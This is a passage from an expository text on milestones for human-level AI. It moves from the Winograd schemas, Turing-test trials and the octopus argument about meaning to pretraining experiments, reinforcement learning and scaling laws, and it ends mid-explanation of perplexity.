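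Statistical methods did work better, although not at first. The top score in a contest based on the schemas was 58 percent, according to a web page also titled *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, and guessing would score about 50. In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* listed Winograd schemas among the tasks at which language models succeeded. Nobody had written out the knowledge for these models in a formal language, so either the models had picked up much of it from text, or the schemas contained patterns that their designers had missed.

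### A machine that could read everything

In an interview in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), Stuart Russell said that as soon as machines can read, a machine can read basically every book ever written. A person who reads a book a week for sixty years finishes about 3,000. Russell concluded that once an AGI gets past "kindergarten reading level", it will have a much bigger knowledge base than any human has ever had. He therefore thought machines were unlikely ever to spend time at a level comparable to people.

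Russell was describing what reading would add to "an AGI", a machine that already has general abilities. He thought it would greatly widen the machine's knowledge, but he was not arguing that a machine that can read will soon be generally intelligent. In his account, reading is one component, which could arrive early or late. He told Ford that superhuman tools for strategic reasoning might come before the ability to read complex text.

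He said that one piece still missing in 2018 was a clear way to turn language into knowledge that a reasoning process could use. His test was to have a machine read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems. The problems couldn't be multiple choice, and the machine would have to show its derivations so that an examiner could see it had solved them for the right reasons. It should then do the same with textbooks on physics, biology and materials. This is much harder than ordinary reading comprehension, where the answer is often somewhere in the passage, because a chemistry student has to combine several principles from the book to solve a problem that the book never mentions.

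Language models complicate the test in a way Russell didn't discuss. He imagined a machine that learns chemistry from the textbook, but a model pretrained on a large part of the web has already processed a lot of text about chemistry. If it does well on the exam, an examiner can't tell whether the textbook helped. A cleaner test would use a subject that the training data didn't cover, such as an invented chemistry with its own elements and rules.

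Russell thought that other breakthroughs were needed besides reading, including the ability to act over long periods. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, could look 20 or sometimes 30 steps ahead, whereas typing one paragraph takes tens of millions of commands to the muscles. People cope by planning at several levels. For example, someone decides to fly to Paris tomorrow and works out the smaller steps later. Russell said that researchers did not understand how a machine could come up with the high-level actions. He also thought that logic and programming languages offered good ways to represent knowledge, but that nobody had worked out how to combine them with the learning abilities of neural networks.

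He told Ford that breakthroughs like these had nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines. For language, this turned out to be largely wrong. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) traces the advance to the transformer, a 2017 network design. Earlier language networks read a text one word at a time and compressed what they had read into a fixed-size summary, so they lost early details. A transformer processes the whole text at once and uses the other words to interpret each one. The idea was new, but much of its value was that developers could train on far more text by using many processors in parallel.

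Russell was more accurate about breadth, since language models can answer questions on an enormous range of subjects. But GPT-5's uneven scores on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues showed that a system can read very well and still lack the ability to retain new information, which every competent employee has. This supports treating reading as an enabling milestone rather than as a sign that the other abilities have arrived.

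### What chess does to the argument

Chess is a reason to be cautious about inferring general intelligence from a single hard task. Turing wrote in 1950 that many people thought an abstract activity like chess would be the best place to start in making machines compete with people intellectually. As an alternative, he described giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it to understand and speak English, as one would teach a child. He thought researchers should try both approaches.

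IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves and replies, skipping lines that could not affect its choice, and scoring the positions it reached. Russell described it to Ford as a demonstration of algorithms from thirty years earlier, which programmers had gradually improved and run on faster hardware. Chess had a reputation as a test of intellect, and good human players draw on memory, planning and judgment that are useful elsewhere, but Deep Blue's skill did not carry over to anything else. Even AlphaZero, which taught itself three board games, could not have played poker, because its method required the whole position to be visible.

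Chess had looked like a good milestone because people use general intelligence to play it and nobody knew how to play it well without general intelligence. It seemed to follow that a machine that played well must have it. But the second premise described only what researchers knew at the time. To call a task AI-complete is therefore to hypothesize that no narrow method will ever accomplish it, and one narrow method that does is enough to refute the hypothesis. Levesque and colleagues made the same point about captchas, the distorted digits that websites use to keep out programs. People need some thought to read them, but a classifier trained on an enormous collection of distorted digits might do just as well without any wider ability.

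The argument for needing general intelligence is stronger for language than for chess, because chess has fixed rules and a conversation can turn to any subject. The history of machine language use partly supports this argument, since no system mastered language while remaining useless at everything else, as Deep Blue did with chess. Keller and Eisenmann describe a move from systems built for one task to generalist models that can do a vast range of tasks. Using language well apparently does require a fairly general system, but the AI-completeness hypothesis overestimated how general it must be, since models became fluent while they still had large gaps in other abilities.

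### Machines that pass the Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported a careful trial of Turing's test, 75 years after he proposed it. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then chose which one was human. Each participant played eight games, four of them as interrogator. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and analyzed 1,023 games.

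They tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 each played under two sets of instructions. In the minimal version, the model was instructed to convince the interrogator that it was human and given some background, including recent news. The persona version also instructed it to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and keeps most replies under five words. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human, so random guessing would give 50 percent.

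| System | Instructions | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four. They rejected ELIZA most of the time, so a result near 50 percent wouldn't simply mean that they weren't paying attention. But the Prolific workers identified the human correctly in only 73 percent of their games against ELIZA, so a program from the 1960s came close to the 70 percent in Turing's prediction. That figure was evidently too easy a target to be strong evidence of intelligence.

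The interrogators mostly didn't use the freedom that was supposed to make the test demanding. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Their reasons for choosing one player over the other were most often about style. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they picked a player as human because it didn't know something, and the model had instructions not to show wide knowledge as part of its persona. Turing thought a machine would mainly need intelligence to pass for human, but by 2025 a model had to hide some of its abilities to pass.

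Jones and Bergen say that the test measures humanlikeness and doesn't measure intelligence directly. They dispute the idea that the models won by simple tricks, since a model had to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. This is a fair point about fluency, because a program that couldn't follow the conversation would have failed even if it used slang. But the persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without giving it any new ability to reason, so much of its margin over people came from its conversational style. The experiment showed that a machine can replace a stranger in a short chat. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct verdicts, any of which would bring the test closer to the unrestricted one in the argument about AI-completeness.

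*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a smaller trial in Finland, where the researchers had expected the less familiar language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. They clearly didn't find it easy to spot the machine, though 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to do so.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

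For the linguists who doubt that a system can learn meaning from text, even a much harder test of conversation would miss the point. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known version of this objection. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions (E) and the communicative intents (I) that speakers use them to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

M is a set of pairs, each made up of an expression e and an intent i. For example, one pair might join "Open the window!" to a speaker's wish for fresh air. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A system trained only on text is given only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text can supply the intents.

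Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one islander's replies, though it has never seen anything on land. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes her new coconut catapult, the octopus sends back praise, because similar messages used to get praise. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't help.

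The story combines a definition of meaning with a prediction that a system trained only on text will eventually fail when a new situation calls for a useful answer. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models do far better with such requests. Bender and Koller had argued that more text wouldn't help, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But this is a problem only for a system that memorizes, since one that learns general patterns can give a sensible answer to a question it has never seen.

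The definition is harder to test, and it also affects whether translation counts as AI-complete. Bender and Koller accept that if programs trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as accurately as programs trained on translated examples, then accurate translation would not require understanding. On their view, a machine could score very high on language tasks and still understand nothing, so the scores could not serve as a diagnostic milestone for understanding. They note that their argument does not cover systems that learn from photographs linked to text, or from examples in which people have marked how two sentences are related. Today's leading models learn from human ratings as well as text, and many also process images, so the argument as stated applies only to the text-only part of their training.

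Piantadosi and Hill reject the definition, pointing out that words such as "justice" have meaning although there is nothing to point at. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps a person has seen. People could recognize a stamp made of glass, or one bigger than a house, because they know a stamp's role: someone buys it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. On this account, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and text contains a lot of information about those relations. Manning's view of meaning as a network of connections is similar, and both accounts allow understanding to come in degrees.

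Piantadosi and Hill also cite experiments that bear on the octopus. In one, a model trained on text recovered much of the layout of color space, meaning which colors are close to which, without ever seeing a color. In another, language models needed only a few examples linking words to the things they describe to match their own structure to the real one. An octopus with a good network of concepts might therefore need to see only a few objects to work out what many other words refer to. They concede that the octopus would still lack part of the meaning of "coconut", and that experience of acting in the world may lead to the richest understanding, but they claim it would have the rest of the word's meaning.

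Another reply accepts that words must refer to things but denies that each speaker needs direct contact with them. People can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has used his name since he was alive. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from 2026, reports Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that language models' words may refer to things in the same way, because the models are trained on what such a community has written. The survey also describes Ellie Pavlick's position that researchers should settle the matter by studying what models represent internally, not by thought experiment alone.

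Language researchers were evenly split in 2022 on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. In a survey of 480 of them that year, cited in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), 51 percent agreed that it could. Mitchell and Krakauer separate three questions: whether it is a category error to speak of understanding in such systems at all; whether the models form concepts like those people use, which include knowledge of causes; and, if they don't, whether a vast enough collection of statistical patterns could serve the same purpose. They suggest that machines may have a different kind of understanding from people, better suited to problems where much knowledge has been recorded, while human understanding works better where data are scarce and causes are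 clear.

The third question matters most for judging progress toward human-level AI. Since the standard is the work a system can do, a lack of humanlike meaning counts against the system only where its work suffers. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a case where the work seemed to suffer. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so they expect chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent. After changes like this, GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief. Ullman took this as evidence that the model didn't really keep track of what people believe. In 2025, Pi and colleagues found that many of these errors had a simpler cause. The models hadn't inferred that a person can see what is in a transparent bag, and when the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the errors disappeared. The models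 did have the kind of gap in physical knowledge that Bender and Koller would expect, but more text often filled it.

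## Training experiments on unlabelled text, images and sound

Researchers couldn't determine from arguments about compression and meaning how much a machine would learn from unlabelled data, so they trained networks on such data and tested what else the networks could do. The most telling tests were on tasks outside the training objective. For example, a network that can translate after being trained to predict the next word of web pages has picked up an ability that nobody set out to teach, unlike a network trained on labelled translations. Between 2018 and 2020, networks trained on text showed such abilities on dozens of tasks, while networks trained on images and sound mostly became good components for systems that still needed labels.

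### Predicting the next word

In next-word prediction, a network predicts each word of a passage from the words before it, so a 500-word passage provides about 500 training examples. After training, the network can write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the text.

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, used this method on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned the network, now known as GPT-1, by continuing its training on labelled examples of each task. They hardly changed the network for this, adding one small output layer and writing every task as a single string of text. For a multiple-choice question, for example, each string contained a passage, the question and one of the answers, and the network scored each answer in turn.

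GPT-1 beat the best earlier result on 9 of 12 datasets. Accuracy rose from 53.3 to 59.0 percent on questions from school English exams, and from 77.6 to 86.5 percent on choosing the right ending for a short story. To find out how much the unlabelled books contributed, the researchers trained the same network on the labelled examples alone. It averaged 59.9 over eight tasks, compared with 74.7 for the pretrained version. Pretraining helped most in judging how similar two sentences are, raising the score from 30.9 to 82.0. It added only about two points on a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where GPT-1 also scored lower than an earlier system.

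GPT-1 still learned the last step of each task from labelled examples. But OpenAI reported in its announcement that the network could begin to do some tasks before it had seen any labels. To classify a film review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked which word the network rated more likely to come next, "positive" or "negative". This method was right about 80 percent of the time. Untrained networks, with their numbers set at random, did no better than chance on such tests, so the ability must have come from training on books.

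### Predicting hidden words

In masked prediction, the training procedure hides some of the words in a text at random, and the network predicts each hidden word from the words on both sides. Given "The dog … its bone in the garden" with the verb missing, a next-word predictor can use only "The dog". A masked predictor can also use "its bone in the garden", which makes "buried" much more likely than "barked". *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the training procedure for BERT, a network from Google, selected 15 percent of the words for prediction. According to *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024), BERT's training text contained 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia.

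*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported new records on eleven language tasks after fine-tuning. On GLUE, a collection of such tasks, GPT-1 had raised the best score from 68.9 to 72.8, and BERT raised it to 80.5 a few months later. Being able to continue any text turned out to matter more than the extra points, because people can phrase almost any task as a text to continue. A network trained to fill gaps isn't well suited to writing, although BERT's scores had made masked prediction seem the better method.

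### Tasks that nobody trained the model to do

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, dropped the labelled step altogether. They reasoned that a translation exercise can be a single string, made up of an instruction, an English sentence and the French equivalent. A model that predicts such strings well has to predict the French part, which amounts to translating. In their notation, a general system should compute

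p(output | input, task)

and a language model does this whenever the task and the input come earlier in the text than the output. Web pages also contain many such exercises by accident. In one page from the training data, a man says that he hates the word "perfume" and that it's somewhat better in French: "parfum".

The team's largest model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The team trained it on text from about eight million web pages, chosen because Reddit users had linked to them and other users had upvoted the links. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. They then tested GPT-2 on a series of tasks without fine-tuning it.

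GPT-2's best result was in reading comprehension. On CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts, it scored 55 on a measure of how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct one. People score about 89. Three of the four baseline systems did no better than GPT-2, although they had learned from more than 127,000 labelled questions. But the researchers found that GPT-2 often used simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the text.

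GPT-2 was barely competent on other tasks. It answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly. The researchers got it to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a summary, after each one. Its summaries scored only slightly better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the shorthand, the score fell by 6.4 points, which shows that a few words could steer the model toward a task. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) also reports that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

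The model would have made a poor product, but it was an important experiment because a single model had started to do several unrelated tasks, and larger versions did them better. It scored 70.7 percent on the Winograd schemas, compared with an earlier record of 63.7 and more than 92 for people. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for the 273 schemas and found only one in a context that gave the answer away.

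### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3 had the same training objective as GPT-2 and more than a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) mainly examined the effect of putting solved examples in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. The prompt typically contained between 10 and 100 examples followed by an unsolved case. The network's parameters did not change, so any improvement had to come from the way it processed the prompt.

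| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Questions people typed into a search engine | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Spelling a reversed word forwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

On trivia, the final score beat that of the best system that both trained on labelled questions and looked up articles. In the last-word test, examples can show that the answer must end the sentence. The passage alone doesn't indicate this, since many words could reasonably continue it. A single example lowered the score, but several made the pattern clear.

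Brown and colleagues designed the word puzzles because such strings probably don't appear on web pages. GPT-3 could solve hardly any of them without examples in the prompt, so it seems to have learned from those examples how to remove the symbols. In arithmetic tests, it added two-digit numbers perfectly, three-digit numbers with 80 percent accuracy and four-digit numbers with about 25 percent. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit sums right. To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the sums, the team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3's errors also looked like errors of calculation, such as failing to carry a one.

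These results don't prove that GPT-3 learned new tasks on the spot, because, as Brown and colleagues say, it may sometimes have recognized a task from its training. Its ability to translate, for example, must have come from pretraining, since 64 sentences are too few to learn French from. This matters less for judging progress than it seems to, because picking the right skill out of thousands from a few examples is useful in itself.

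GPT-3's abilities were also uneven. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT (69.0) but far below the best fine-tuned system (89.0). On the part of the benchmark that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance. The team also discovered too late that a programming error had left some test items in the training data. They judged that this had little effect on most scores and marked the scores they considered doubtful.

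### Translation without paired sentences

Translation was an especially clear test of unsupervised learning, because earlier programs had learned it from sentences translated by people. In 2017, two teams, one led by Mikel Artetxe and the other by Guillaume Lample, trained systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no sentences matched between them.

Their main technique was back-translation. Suppose a program can roughly translate French into English word by word. It turns a real French sentence into bad English. A second program then trains to translate the bad English back into the original French. Its target is always a sentence that a French speaker wrote, so its French improves even though its input is clumsy. The two programs swap roles repeatedly, and each produces better training data for the other.

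Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much the wording overlaps with a human translation. Radford and colleagues report that by 2019 Artetxe's team had reached 33.5 from French to English on a standard test. GPT-2 scored 11.5, higher than several of the 2017 systems, although Radford's team hadn't intended it to translate. They had filtered foreign-language pages out of its training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly one five-hundredth of what earlier unsupervised systems used.

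With 64 example pairs in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 39.2 in the same direction, above the best supervised score Brown and colleagues could find, 35.0, though they suspected that better systems existed. From English into Romanian it scored only 21.0, compared with 35.2 for earlier unsupervised systems. English made up 93 percent of GPT-3's training text, so much of its success in translating into English came from having learned how English sentences are formed.

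### Images and sound

LeCun had expected the breakthrough to come from video. In 2017 he told Communications of the ACM that if a machine watched thousands of hours of it, "it will eventually figure out how the world works". In 2012, a Google team had obtained an encouraging result by training a large network on unlabelled still frames from YouTube and finding a unit that responded to cats' faces. But labels were still the better choice for practical work. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, recalls that unsupervised learning was obviously the right way to learn but "a complete waste of time" for anyone who needed results soon. He quotes the researcher Richard Socher's advice from March 2017 to label data for a week instead of spending a month on an unsupervised problem.

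What changed this for images was contrastive learning, which replaces the task of predicting every pixel with a multiple-choice question. In SimCLR, a method from 2020, the training procedure works as follows:

1. It takes a batch of photographs and makes two altered copies of each, for example by cropping them differently and changing their colors.
2. The network turns every copy into a list of numbers.
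3. For one copy, a, the procedure compares its list with the lists for all the other copies in the batch. One of these, b, came from the same photograph.
4. It adjusts the network so that a and b become more alike and a becomes less like the rest.

Write s(a, k) for the similarity between the lists for copies a and k. The loss for the pair is

loss = −log₂ [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, k)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every copy k except a itself, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The fraction in brackets acts as the probability that the network gives to the right partner, so the loss is its surprise in bits, just as in next-word prediction. (Researchers usually use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

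Suppose the exponential term is 8 for the right partner and 1 for each of eight wrong candidates. The right partner's share of the total is 8/16, so the loss is one bit. If training raises the partner's term to 56, its share becomes 56/64 and the loss falls to about 0.2 bits. A network that gave every picture the same numbers would make all nine terms equal, for a loss of about 3.2 bits. Including wrong candidates in the loss therefore rules out this trivial solution, which LeCun's own design needs penalties to avoid.

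This procedure uses no labels, but people still put knowledge into it when they choose the alterations. Changing colors at random teaches the network that color doesn't matter. That helps it recognize cars, which come in many colors, but would make it worse at sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones.

Researchers usually test such a network by freezing it and training one simple layer on top with labelled images. In this test, SimCLR's largest network matched a standard network trained entirely with labels. In August 2020, Irpan singled out SimCLR and two related methods, MoCo and BYOL, and wrote that unsupervised learning had improved much faster than he expected but was "definitely not" good enough yet. It has since come much closer. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, learned from images without labels. On many tasks, its frozen features did better than those of models trained with labels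 or captions, particularly on tasks that require describing each part of a picture, such as outlining objects.

In 2020, wav2vec 2.0 combined the two ideas for speech. Stretches of each recording were hidden, and the network had to pick out the true content of each gap from among wrong candidates. After training on many thousands of hours of untranscribed speech, the network needed only minutes of transcribed speech to learn to produce usable transcripts. Similarly, a child learning to read has already listened to speech for years and only has to learn the spelling.

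These were successes for learning without labels, but they were narrower than GPT-3's. GPT-3 can attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. A frozen image network such as SimCLR's produces an excellent representation of a photograph, but a developer must still train another model to use it.

The difference comes from the data rather than the training method. Irpan points to Image GPT, in which OpenAI applied the design of its language models to images. It worked reasonably well, but systems designed for images did better, and it didn't become a general problem solver. Text is easier to predict than pixels, and it contains examples of people carrying out intellectual tasks, such as questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries. A video of a teacher at a blackboard contains such a task too, but most of its pixels show the wall. Users can also tell a language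 model what they want in the same form as its training data, whereas there's no obvious way to ask for a translation in video frames.

### What prediction left out

In 2020, Brown and colleagues already expected pure prediction to reach its limits. The training objective gives every word equal weight, so getting a date wrong is penalised no more than choosing an unexpected adjective. It also trains a model to continue text, whereas users usually want it to carry out a task. Given a question, a pretrained model may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. They noted that GPT-3 had not been trained on video or physical interaction. As remedies, they suggested learning objectives from people, using reinforcement learning and training on images.

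Post-training supplies the first two of these. Developers usually start by having people write good answers to sample requests and training the model to predict those answers. Next, people pick the better answer in each of a set of pairs. A second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as a reward for training the model.

A later form of reinforcement learning replaces human opinion with an automatic check. The model attempts a maths problem or a coding task, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training collects several attempts at each problem and makes the successful ones more likely. This produced the large improvements in reasoning that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed in 2024 and 2025.

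### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning can create abilities, as when AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules, but it's less obvious that it does so in a language model. It can only strengthen a correct solution that the model has already produced. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, a batch of eight attempts will contain at least one success about 8 percent of the time. If it never solves the problem, every reward is 0 and there is no correct solution to strengthen.

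Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model's chance of success on each attempt is p, its chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Two imaginary problems show why the number of attempts matters so much.

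| | Before training, 1 attempt | After training, 1 attempt | Before training, 256 attempts | After training, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 2% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Average | 3.5% | 45% | nearly 100% | 50% |

The results over 256 attempts show that training made one solution reliable but caused the model to lose the other. Judged only on single attempts, the model would appear to have become far more capable.

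Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the models they had started from overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a training run by the team itself, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

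Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the team read the solutions to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school-level problems that the base model rarely solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning. The pattern also held for programs, which are even harder to get right by luck because they must pass every test. The evidence that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions is weaker in one respect, because the team analysed the probability that the base model assigned to them for only two problems.

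By contrast, distillation helped a small model solve more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. The small model learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. It could evidently learn more than reinforcement learning had taught it.

The study covered publicly available models of up to 32 billion parameters and the training methods of early 2025, so it doesn't set a limit for the much larger systems that came later. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. Soon afterwards, ProRL, a paper from Nvidia researchers, reported that it did. After much longer training on a wider variety of tasks, a small model solved some problems that its base model had failed to solve in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a model can go beyond its base,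 in this case with a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. A curriculum could plausibly help by producing more successes to reward. If practice on easier problems raises the chance of solving a hard one from 0.1 to 5 percent, the share of eight-attempt batches with at least one success rises from under 1 percent to about a third.

The two sides may also disagree more in wording than in substance. If a task has twenty steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right half the time will succeed in about one attempt in a million, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will succeed in more than a third. The first model could in principle already do the task, but nobody could have used it for that, so a definition of human-level AI based on the work a system can do should count the difference as a new ability.

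The dispute still matters for forecasting. If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions reliable, then the quality of the pretrained model limits what developers can get out of it, and forecasters can learn a lot about the finished system from measurements of pretraining. If instead long training on checkable tasks can go well beyond the base model, progress may be fastest in mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers, and it may appear before text prediction improves.

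## Prediction error as a measure of progress

GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all learned by predicting the next word, and each did so better than the one before. Researchers usually measure how well a model has learned from unlabelled data by its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text it has not seen. By 2020 they could forecast a model's loss before training it, and later studies found that models with lower loss usually do better on benchmarks. Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published loss figures that developers normally keep secret. These figures show how closely prediction error follows other signs of progress, and where they diverge.

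### How loss falls as models grow

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a very regular curve. For a model with plenty of training text, their law is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The loss therefore falls by 5 percent, whether the model grows from a million parameters to two million or from a billion to two billion. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The team found laws of the same shape for the amount of training text and the amount of computation.

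Taken literally, this law lets the loss of a big enough model approach zero. Real text doesn't allow that, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the surprise that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data. The other two terms are the surprise added by having too few parameters and too little text.

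DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher. The team used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times as much text. The law gives these losses for the two models:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
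| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher, even though the difference between the two models' predicted losses looks trivial.

The floor is hard to estimate. Researchers who redid the fit in 2024 put it at about 1.82, a large change given that Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.25 above the original floor. The laws also describe one way of building and training models, and better methods shift the whole curve. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared 231 models and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved roughly every eight months.

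### Whether lower loss means greater ability

A law that predicts loss helps measure progress only if loss correlates with things people care about. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models of different sizes on the same text. Models with the same loss got nearly the same benchmark scores, whatever their size. On some tests, including school mathematics problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2, then began to climb. That threshold depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so it can't be applied to another developer's models. The researchers also identified it only after they had tested the models.

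Also in 2024, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public models from many organizations. They measured the number of bits per character each model needed to encode text, which allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently. In each of three areas (knowledge, programming and mathematics), the correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a downward-sloping line.

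Both studies concentrated on models that had only been through pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a study from November 2026, looked at finished reasoning models instead. He took 19 models with publicly available parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted the equation

capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The loss is measured on the underlying pretrained model and adjusted for differences in tokens. The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The equation accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores.

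The constant c was 6.9 points a year, so if two models have equally good pretrained bases but one is released a year later, the fit predicts that the later one will score 6.9 points higher. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so roughly half of their progress didn't show up in the loss. The uncertainty range for that share is wide, from 35 to 75 percent, and Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for the leading closed models. Still, it fits the two earlier studies quite well. Loss is a good guide to what a pretrained model can do, but it only partly predicts how capable the model will be after developers have worked on it further.

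### OpenAI publishes its record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of 13 of the company's pretrained models, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. His former colleague Sutskever had made a similar argument. Pachocki concludes that the best way to understand the pace of AI is to track how fast the compressors are improving.

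The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company knows is not on the web. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, records that they considered this code their best test and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

Pachocki's figures run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that they use natural logarithms, so

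perplexity = e^loss

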